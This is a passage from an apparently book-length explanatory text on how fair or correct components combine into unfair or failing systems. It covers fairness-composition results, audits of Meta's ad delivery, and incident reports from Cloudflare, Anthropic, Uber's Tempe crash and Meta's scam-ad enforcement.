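Correcting a component and rerunning the chain works best when people can recognize a wrong decision. Unfairness is harder to recognize, because each decision can look reasonable while one group does worse overall. Between 2017 and 2020, computer scientists proved that a chain of fair models can be unfair, so auditing each model separately can miss the problem. Audits of Facebook's advertising have since found skewed results even when the advertisers' own choices were neutral.

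### How small gaps multiply

Suppose a company selects employees in several stages, and qualified members of one group pass each stage at 90% of the other group's rate. After two stages, their overall pass rate is 81% of the other group's (0.9 × 0.9). After four stages, it is 66%. An auditor who accepts a 10% gap at each stage would approve all four stages.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out when the ratios between groups at each stage can be multiplied. They started from equal opportunity, a standard under which qualified people have the same chance of a favorable decision regardless of group. Among qualified applicants, let *r*₁ be one group's chance of an interview divided by the other's, and *r*₂ the same ratio for getting the job after an interview. Nobody gets the job without an interview, so each group's chance of getting it is the product of its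 chances at the two stages, and the overall ratio is *r*₁*r*₂.

An example is a company that interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires 2. Ninety applicants belong to a majority group and ten to a minority, and the same proportion of each group is qualified. The table gives the expected numbers under different preferences.

| Rate for minority applicants, relative to the majority | Interviewed (majority, minority) | Hired (majority, minority) |
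|---|---|---|
| Equal at both stages | 18, 2 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| Triple at the interview stage | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Triple at the hiring stage | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Triple at the interview stage, one third at the hiring stage | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |

In the last row, someone who audited only the interviews would find a strong preference for minority applicants, although those applicants get no more jobs than they would with no preference. But a later stage can't always undo the effect of an earlier one. If the company interviews only one or two minority applicants, it can't hire more than that.

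The multiplication also requires both stages to define "qualified" the same way, and real companies often don't. Suppose two groups each have 100 people who could do the job. In the first group, 80 have a good résumé, but in the second only 50 do, because fewer had help writing one. If the recruiter interviews everyone with a good résumé and the interviewers hire half the capable people they meet, the company hires 40 people from the first group and 25 from the second.

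Each stage treats the groups identically by its own standard, but the second group's final rate is 62.5% of the first group's. Whether the recruiter made a mistake depends on whether a good résumé was the right thing to look for, so blame again depends on a specification.

### Fair advertisers competing for one slot

Equal opportunity concerns group averages. Individual fairness is a stricter standard that requires similar people to have similar chances. If *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are two people's chances of a favorable decision, it requires

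|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*),

where *D* measures how much the two people differ for the purpose at hand, from 0 for no difference to 1. Somebody has to supply *D*, which is the main obstacle to using this standard in practice.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that a combination of fair decisions can be unfair, where a fair decision is one in which people's chances differ by no more than their relevant qualities do. Suppose one student has a 50% chance of admission at each of two colleges and another has a 1% chance at each, and this 49-point gap matches the difference in their abilities. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 75% and about 2%, a gap of 73 points. With enough colleges the gap would shrink again, but most students apply to only a few.

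Combining different kinds of decisions can also produce unfair results. Suppose a university admits ten students with identical academic records, and its aid office gives each of them a 40% chance of full funding. Two of the students can afford to attend without aid, but the other eight can't. Neither office has favored anyone, yet students with the same record have very different chances of attending.

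Their best-known result concerns two advertisers who compete for one ad slot. Two people are equally qualified for a job, so a fair employer must bid for both with the same probability, say 90%. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 80% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, which is fair by the seller's standard because the first person is much more likely to buy. If the seller always wins when both bid, the job ad appears to the first person with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.9, or 18%, and to the second with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.9, or 72%.

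The proof uses the same construction, with two people who are equal for one advertiser's purpose and different for the other's. The second advertiser's preferences then determine who is left for the first. Dwork and Ilvento extended the proof to show that, for every rule for choosing between two bids, including random ones, some pair of separately fair advertisers will produce an unfair result. Removing the household-goods ads would give both people the same chance of seeing the job ad, but it's hard to say that the seller did anything wrong.

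The platform can avoid the problem by choosing an advertiser at random before either one considers the person. With even odds, each person has a 45% chance of seeing the job ad. But the chosen advertiser may not want to bid, which leaves the slot empty. The chance of seeing any ad falls from 98% to 85% for the first person and from 92% to 55% for the second.

An employer who bids more to solve the problem may only hide it. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 40 of the women are new mothers, for whom the household-goods seller always outbids the employer. The employer's ad reaches 60 men but only 36 women, so the employer raises its bids for women until the ad reaches 60 women too. An audit by gender now finds balance, but none of those 60 women is a new mother. The employer may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

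Dwork and Ilvento also proved that, conversely, a component that looks unfair can make the whole fair. In their example, a school holds soccer tryouts before orchestra auditions, and anyone who makes the soccer team can't join the orchestra. Suppose two students play music equally well, but one has a 50% chance of making the soccer team and the other has none. If the orchestra accepts each of them with 60% probability when they audition, their overall chances of joining it are 30% and 60%. The orchestra can equalize their chances at 30% by turning the second student away at random half the time.

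An auditor who checked only the orchestra would find that it accepts one of two equally good musicians twice as often as the other, and would raise a false alarm. But the orchestra achieves equality by making one student worse off and the other no better off, and the correction stops working if the soccer coach starts choosing differently.

### Two fair stages and an unlimited gap

Unfairness usually grows gradually when people go through the same kind of decision several times. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan showed in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) that it can grow without limit in just two stages if the second stage compares people only with those who remain after the first.

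In one example, a company divides all its candidates into ten teams and hires one team at random. Everyone has a 10% chance of a job, so the hiring is fair. The manager then promotes everyone if the company hired team 7, and nobody otherwise. The manager treats all members of a team alike, so this stage also passes an audit that compares colleagues. But a person hired with team 7 is certain to be promoted, while an equally able person hired with team 3 has no chance.

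The size of the gap depends on whom the auditor counts. Among people who were hired, the chances of promotion differ by 100 percentage points. Among all candidates, they differ by only 10 points, because each candidate had a 90% chance of not being hired. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the first measure may matter more when promotion comes long after hiring.

No real manager would use this rule, but ordinary pay policies can have a similar effect. In one of their examples, Alice, Eve and Frank are equally able. Alice and Eve work on a strong team, while Frank is the best member of a weaker one. If each team divides a bonus of 100 according to ability, Alice and Eve get 35 each and Frank gets 57. George, Frank's much less able teammate, gets 36. If the company instead gives everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average ability, Alice and Eve get 60 each and Frank gets 40.

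A company that puts its most talented minority employees on the same team for mutual support therefore reduces their pay under the first rule, while spreading them among weaker colleagues reduces it under the second. The team assignments and the bonus rule do harm only in combination, so it makes little sense to ask which one is unfair.

A company could also do this on purpose by putting nearly every minority employee on a team with a slightly more able majority colleague. The teams would have similar average ability, so comparing averages would not reveal the unfairness. But minority employees would rarely be promoted, because they would rarely be the best on their team.

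The proposed remedy is to design the first stage for a family of possible second stages. If similar candidates have similar chances of joining each kind of team, managers can later choose any bonus rule from the agreed family without making the result unfair. The people hiring need to know the limits on those rules in advance, but not which rule the managers will choose.

### Skewed ads for homes and jobs

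These proofs show that fair components can produce unfair results when combined, but only field tests can show whether they do so in practice. Dwork and Ilvento point to research by Lambrecht and Tucker on ads for careers in science and technology. The ads were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly, because demand from other advertisers made it more expensive to show ads to some people.

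Facebook's ad system shows that correcting one stage may not be enough. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains that removing the options to target ads by demographic group stopped advertisers from discriminating directly. Audits then found skew in ad delivery, in which the platform decides who sees an ad and what the advertiser pays. Housing and job ads reached races and genders unevenly even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

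Auditors separate the platform's role from the advertiser's by using paired ads, a method that Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced in 2019. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how three of them used it in earlier audits, including a 2021 audit of job ads. They ran ads for different opportunities at the same time, aimed at the same people and facing the same rival advertisers, so neither targeting nor competition could explain why one ad reached more women or more Black users than the other. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the auditors chose audiences in which a person's location indicated their race.

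The effects of the platform's models are harder to separate from those of its users' behavior. If women are less likely to click on a certain job ad, even a perfectly accurate click model will lead the platform to show the ad to fewer women. Comparing ads for two jobs with the same requirements can rule out differences in qualifications, but not differences in which ad people want to click. An auditor would need both the model's predictions and the actual clicks to find out whether the model exaggerates a real difference. Past ad delivery also affects the data from which later models learn.

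### What Meta changed after 2022

In 2022, Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice alleged discrimination in its housing ads. Meta agreed to build a system that would bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. The agreement measures the remaining gap, called the variance, as

½ Σ |*e*₉ − *d*₉|,

where *d*₉ is the share of an ad's showings that went to group *g*, and *e*₉ is that group's share of all ads shown to the eligible audience in the past 30 days. If men and women each have a share of 50% and the ad's showings go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and for 81% by estimated race.

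Meta introduced the system in 2023. It regularly measures who has seen an ad and raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. A model determines whether to raise or lower a bid from a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, without receiving the user's race or gender. This is much like the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues warned about, since one model compensates for skew that other models produce.

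The consulting firm Guidehouse checks every four months whether Meta meets the targets. Meta pays the firm and supplies the figures, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance from them. Guidehouse runs no test ads and receives no information about costs, so it can catch an arithmetic mistake much more easily than one in the underlying data.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ad twice, once with a housing label, which should turn the system on, and once without it. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they used ads for other things, such as golf, hair products and insurance. They ran 36 pairs, and each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. In the 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% for every ad without the label and below 10% for every ad with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by gender was already below 5% without the label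 in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads with the label. This weakens the figures, because those ads were likely to come out close to their own average. The test shows that the system pulls very different ads toward a similar audience, but it can't establish that this audience is the right one.

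Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply. The researchers ran the hair-product ad three times with the job label and three times with the credit label.

| Label | Share of showings that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit labels left the variance above 10%. This was only one ad, but the difference from the housing label is large.

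With the correction, the ads with the housing label also reached 9.8% fewer people on average across the 36 pairs, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. As with the orchestra's solution, the groups become more equal partly because fewer people get the opportunity.

This outcome may have been avoidable. When the researchers instead split the $20 equally among separate ads for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates it from surnames and zip codes, so it could split the budget for them.

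The settlement's targets also count showings rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets give small ads the same weight as large ones. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of showings. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller ads, leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta uses it.

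### Finding the stage but not the model

The paired audits can attribute skew to the delivery stage as a whole because they hold the advertiser's choices fixed. The housing-label test can attribute a change to whatever the label activates. It controls for rival advertisers less well, because the researchers gave the two copies of each ad different audiences to keep them from competing with each other. They repeated every test on three audiences to reduce this problem.

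Neither kind of audit can identify the model responsible. Meta ranks ads by

bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

where the action rate is the chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's models control all three numbers, including the bid, since advertisers normally just set a budget.

Suppose an ad has a bid of $2, an estimated action rate of 4% and a quality score worth 2 cents. Its total value is 10 cents, so it beats a rival worth 9 cents. For a user in another group, the same ad totals only 8 cents and loses. The click model may have estimated the action rate at 3%, or the bidding model may have bid $1.50. An outside auditor would see only that the ad was not shown, but Meta's engineers would have to fix a different model in each case.

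Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors protected access to the outputs of the algorithms that produce these totals. An auditor could then replace one number at a time and recalculate who wins, much as Nushi and colleagues did with captions. To learn whether a user would have clicked on an ad that Meta never showed them, the auditor would still need random changes to live auctions, like those made at Bing.

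## Failures in production, 2018–2025: what investigators found

Engineers investigating their own company's failures can usually look up model outputs that an outside auditor can't see. But they have trouble knowing where to look, because they start from a symptom, such as complaints or falling revenue, that many components could have caused.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They sorted the failures by whether machine learning was at the center of the problem and by whether the problem came from the pipeline being distributed, meaning that many computers share the work and have to coordinate. Most of the outages were not centered on machine learning. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that 30%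 were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems.

If an outage could count toward both figures, between 30% and 60% of the outages counted toward neither. McGlohon, who also works at Google, says the usual causes are ordinary, such as poorly tested releases, overloaded servers, or unexpected interactions between two systems.

An engineer who assumes that strange output means a broken model will often waste time. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) illustrates this with an invented online yarn shop. Customers complain about odd search results, and revenue is down. The engineer on duty finds that the model has trained normally and is running without errors. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 recent searches with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. They find that customers want lighter yarn because the weather has turned warm, but the shop's best supplier has run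 out of it. The model recommends strange things because the yarn customers want is out of stock.

The Google figures may still understate the harm models cause. An outage enters the record only when somebody notices it, and a stopped pipeline is much easier to notice than a model whose predictions have become slightly worse. Counting outages also gives a five-minute failure the same weight as a week-long one.

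### A permission change that made visitors look like bots

On November 18, 2025, most of the traffic through Cloudflare's network, which carries requests between websites and their visitors, stopped for about three hours. Cloudflare's unusually detailed report on the failure (Cloudflare, 2025) concerns a machine-learning model that gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a program or a person sent it. Website owners can write rules that use the score, for example to block likely bots.

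The failure passed through four components:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see the details of some underlying tables. The users already had access to these tables, but only indirectly.
2. Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build the model's feature file, which lists the features the model uses. The query named a table but not the database it belonged to. It now returned the columns of the underlying tables too, so the file contained duplicate features.
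3. Cloudflare's systems sent the longer file to every machine in the network, as they did with every new file, so that the model could react quickly to new kinds of bot.
4. The software that ran the model had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file had more than that.

The model normally used about 60 features, well below the limit of 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only about 120. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

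The effect depended on which version of the proxy, the software that passes requests along, a customer was using. The newer version couldn't handle the error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

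The records of a shop on the older version would correctly show that Cloudflare's model had scored an honest customer as a bot and that the shop's own rule had then blocked the customer. But retraining the model or rewriting the rule would not have addressed the cause, a database setting that neither the shop nor the model used directly.

### Why it looked like an attack

Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the permission change one part of the database at a time, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part had handled the query. The whole network recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated, which is unusual for an internal error. Introducing a change in stages normally helps engineers catch a bad one because only a small part of the system fails, but here it disguised the change because each file went to the whole network.

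Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, coincidentally went down at about the same time. This made things worse because some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. In the internal chat, they worried about a recent series of very large attacks.

Cloudflare's engineers also spent about an hour and a half on the wrong component, a storage service called Workers KV. It was returning errors because it depended on the proxy, but it seemed to be causing the failures in other services. At 13:05 the engineers switched it to the older proxy version, which had the same problem but did less damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was responsible, and by 14:30 a good copy had reached the whole network. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) could tell from outside that Cloudflare's servers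 were failing to process requests and that network connections were fine, but tracing the failure to a permission setting required Cloudflare's own records.

The failure also affected a second detection system, Cloudflare's email filter, which temporarily lost a source of data on the reputation of IP addresses and became less accurate at detecting spam. An engineer who looked only at the email filter could easily have blamed its model.

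Cloudflare names the permission change as the trigger, although the change worked as its engineers intended and the database returned more complete results afterwards. As with the corrected click rate that halved a bid, an upstream improvement broke something downstream that relied on the old behavior. The program that built the file was in effect an undeclared consumer of that behavior. Naming the database in the query, checking the file's length before sending it out, or making the proxy keep the last good file would have prevented the outage. Cloudflare's list of repairs includes checking its own files as strictly as customers' files, adding more ways to switch a feature off everywhere, and reviewing how its proxy modules handle errors, but it does not include the model or the permission change.

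### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A few months earlier, Anthropic's engineers had faced complaints that formed no clear pattern. In August and early September 2025, users reported that its Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

- From August 5, a routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first.
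- From August 25, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely pieces of text, called tokens, look likely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The most likely token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates.

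On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made an existing routing fault twenty times as common, though the change itself contained no mistake. Complaints rose that day, but Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

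Once the routing fault had sent a user's request to the wrong server, the system was likely to send that user's later messages there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Some users would have had one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

Engineers noticed a symptom of the compiler bug in December 2024, when the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between calculations at two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic's team had removed the compensation while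 part of the error remained, the reverse of the click-rate example, in which a team fixed an error but left the compensation for it in place.

This bug was very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the bug's behavior changed with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution, so the diagnosis for Sonnet 4 is only probable.

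Several other things slowed the investigation. The company's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Underwood's yarn-shop story also treats privacy as a real constraint, since people's searches can be sensitive. Because the three faults overlapped, repairing one would not have stopped the complaints, so a correct repair could look like a failure.

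Anthropic's public account changed as the company learned more. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults on September 9 and called both resolved. An entry three days later added that the second fault had also affected the Opus 3 model. The full report, published on September 17, described three faults, so anyone who had tried to assign responsibility on September 9 would have worked from an incomplete list.

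Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the live system. In a Hacker News comment that InfoQ quotes, Mike Hearn criticized the plan for relying mainly on more evaluations of the models. He also pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His objection makes sense for a chain of models, because a test of the final answer can reveal a decline without showing which component caused it.

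A similar failure followed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another apparent general decline to three product changes:

- On March 4, the company reduced how much Claude Code's models reason by default, to make them faster.
- On March 26, it released code that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the code clear it at every later turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things.
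- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

Each change affected different users from a different date. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from engineers trying to reproduce it, who took more than a week to find its cause. They identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the model's instructions and rerunning a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. This is a simulated fix like those Nushi and colleagues used, and it worked because the engineers could change one line and hold everything else constant. The company had reduced reasoning deliberately and later called this the wrong tradeoff, so a search for bugs would not have found it.

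### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had the system's recordings, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what each part of the system did in the last seconds before the crash.

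The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. One component labeled each object, and another predicted its path from the label and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded those positions and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
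| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels contributed heavily to the failure, but a stable wrong label would not have helped. When the system briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for an object in the next lane, it predicted that the object would continue along that lane. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continuously recognized them as a pedestrian and tracked their movement.

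The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second, a delay its designers had included because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After that, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Braking within those limits could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

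Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 meters from the point of impact when the delay began, and the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, a car that started braking immediately within the system's limits would still have been going more than 30 mph when it reached her. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With both changes, the car would have been going a little over 20 mph. Raising the limit without removing the delay would have made almost no difference.

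Another safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

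Uber simulated the crash using its software from September 2018, which recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The simulation tested the new software as a whole, so it doesn't show which of Uber's changes would have been enough to prevent the crash.

### What the safety board blamed

The person in the driver's seat, who was there to take over in an emergency, told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and a video service's records showed that her account had been streaming a television program for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

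Video from the front of the car could have misled investigators in the safety driver's favor, because the woman with the bicycle became visible in it only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and could see it much more clearly than it appears in the video. In a police test, an officer driving slowly toward the site could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away.

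The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos of its operators. The board also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

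The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the classifier, even though the classifier never identified the woman correctly. The NTSB expected errors from a system still under development and criticized Uber for not preparing for them. This is a sensible way to deal with learned models that have no exact specification, because investigators can check whether a company planned for errors even when nobody can guarantee that the classifier will be right.

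The board's order of causes is harder to defend as a ranking of responsibility. Uber had designed the system to depend on the operator in this kind of emergency, and it gave her no alert when the one-second delay began. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but so would Volvo's braking system, according to the company's simulations. The NTSB's purpose is to prevent future accidents, and it says that it doesn't assign fault or blame. US law also bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

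### A scam score below the threshold

Like emergency braking, Meta's treatment of advertisers it suspects of fraud follows a rule that turns a model's estimate into an action. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces an investigation that Horwitz published in November 2025, based on internal Meta documents. Before an auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Advertisers who fall below the threshold but still look suspicious have to pay more to win the auction, which the documents call "penalty bids".

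Suppose the fraud model is perfectly calibrated and gives 1,000 advertisers a score of 80%. Then 800 are fraudsters and 200 are honest. Under the 95% rule, Meta bans none of them. Banning them all would stop the 800 but wrongly punish the 200. Because the model's scores are accurate in this example, most of the harm comes from the threshold that people chose.

The penalty makes suspicious ads less competitive, but the model that predicts clicks can offset it. According to the documents, a person who clicks on one scam ad will probably see others, since Meta's system tries to match ads to each user's interests. An invented example based on Meta's ranking formula shows how the two could interact. A scam ad has a bid of $2, an estimated action rate of 4% and a quality score worth 2 cents, for a total of 10 cents. A 3-cent penalty lowers the total to 7 cents, so the ad loses to a rival worth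 9 cents. For a user who has clicked on scams before, the estimated action rate is 6%, which raises the total to 14 cents, or 11 after the penalty, and the scam ad wins. A fixed penalty would therefore protect this user least, even though the fraud model and the click model are both accurate.

According to the documents, Meta shows 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. A 2024 estimate attributed 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, to ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said that the true figure was lower, but did not give it, and that the documents presented a selective view. He also said that the penalties were meant to reduce scam advertising, and that tests after their introduction found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

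A lower threshold would have cost Meta money. According to a document from February 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million for that half-year by Reuters' calculation. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk, about 26 times that amount. Stone replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it was a hard limit, the team could not have removed most of these ads, however good its model was.

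A second Reuters investigation, from December 2025, reported that Meta had a special team working on fraudulent and other banned ads from China in the second half of 2024. The share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue from such ads fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some other restrictions, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and denied that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had ordered its closure. The sequence resembles an experiment, but other things changed at the same time, so the figures can't isolate the team's effect. Still, the fall and the rise both fit the view that what Meta blocked was limited more by its enforcement decisions than by its ability to detect fraud.

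### How Meta traces a bad prediction upstream

Meta's *Improving Reliability through Data-driven Engineering and Culture Changes* (2023) also describes how the company looks for ordinary technical faults in its hundreds of advertising models. Since 2019, Meta has measured each serious incident by the value advertisers lost, which is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by how long it lasts. A fault that costs $100,000 an hour for ten hours does $1 million of damage, while one that costs $1,000 an hour for 60 days does $1.44 million. In recent years, most of the lost value came from slow faults like the second, before engineers could detect them. This supports the suspicion that a count of outages, such as Google's, misses much of the harm from models.

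Meta retrains its models constantly, and each new version, or snapshot, might be faulty. A system called Snapshot Validator tests each snapshot on data kept out of training to determine whether it can serve real traffic. The system compares snapshots with each other because engineers can't easily set an absolute standard for a model's predictions.

If something goes wrong anyway, engineers use a tool called HawkEye, which Meta described in December 2023. It leads them through a series of narrower questions:

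1. When an important measure for a product drops, HawkEye looks for models whose predictions got worse at the same time.
2. It compares the drop with the dates on which new snapshots of those models went live.
3. It looks for features whose values changed along with the predictions. It can also remove features from the model to see how much each one matters, which takes longer but gives stronger evidence.
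4. It follows a suspicious feature back through the data and programs that produced it.
5. If the features look normal, it compares the snapshot's internal numbers with those of earlier, stable snapshots and examines the training data.

Going back to an older snapshot can stop the damage immediately, but the older model becomes less accurate over time, so engineers still need to find the cause.

In the click-rate example, this procedure would work better than checking each model's calibration separately, because engineers would see that the bidding model's predictions had fallen on the same day as the click score it takes as input. But HawkEye detects changes, so it would flag the correction and not the leftover halving, which had not changed.

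Most of the steps rely on timing, but Meta's engineers make thousands of changes to the ads system every day, and many of those changes will coincide with any given drop by chance. Removing a feature is closer to a real test, but like a Shapley value, it measures how much the feature matters, not whether it is wrong. To confirm a cause, engineers would have to restore the suspected component and see whether the predictions recover.

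### What a company's own figures can show

In July 2024, Meta reported that Snapshot Validator had cut the corruption of model snapshots by 74% in two years and protected more than 90% of its ad-ranking models. It also said that better tools had halved the time needed to find the cause of a prediction problem. In 2023, the company had claimed that its reliability program had reduced the overall impact of failures by more than half.

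These figures are good evidence that Meta's engineers found the tools useful, since the company measures the same things repeatedly and spends heavily on the results, but weaker evidence of how well the tools would work elsewhere. Meta doesn't give the number of corrupted snapshots before or after, so the 74% could mean a fall from 100 to 26 or from 10,000 to 2,600. It also doesn't report how many good snapshots the validator rejected, which matters because a validator that rejected everything would stop all corrupted snapshots but also keep the models from ever improving.

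The estimates of time saved don't agree well either. According to the 2023 description of HawkEye, it made debugging an order of magnitude (about ten times) faster, while the 2024 figure of 50% means twice as fast. The estimates may cover different tasks. Neither account defines when an investigation starts and ends, and a team can finish sooner by accepting the first plausible cause.

Companies often choose their own measures too. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. There may have been fewer scams, or users may have stopped reporting them because they got no answer. An internal document from 2023 estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages. Somebody would have to check a random sample of ads to distinguish the two explanations.

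Companies also decide which failures to describe, except where the law requires a report. Cloudflare and Anthropic published embarrassing details, and their customers had seen the error pages and stray Thai characters themselves. Outsiders cannot check a reported percentage in the same way. In Tempe, the NTSB compared the speeds recorded by Uber's system with those in Volvo's separate records, and they matched. Meta has published no comparable test of HawkEye, such as how often the cause it suggests is correct.

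## Language-model agents, 2023–2026: how errors pass from one agent to the next

Most components in earlier chains passed each other numbers, labels or files in a fixed format. A bidding model may use a click rate of 0.02 badly, but it will still treat the number as a click rate. Since 2023, developers have built many chains of language models that write to each other in ordinary prose. ChatDev, an early example, imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and tester. Agents can also use tools, so their mistakes can end up in files and accounts as well as in messages.

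### What changes when components write prose

Ordinary software usually rejects an input of the wrong type, but an agent that expects a list of three names may receive a paragraph and have to guess or stop. *MASLab* (2025), a paper that collects many agent systems in one code base, analyzes failures in a system called AgentVerse, whose first step asks a model for a fixed number of agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, format errors accounted for 53% of failures on one set of questions and 57% on another. These failures are easier to notice than a wrong claim in a fluent message, because the system produces no answer.

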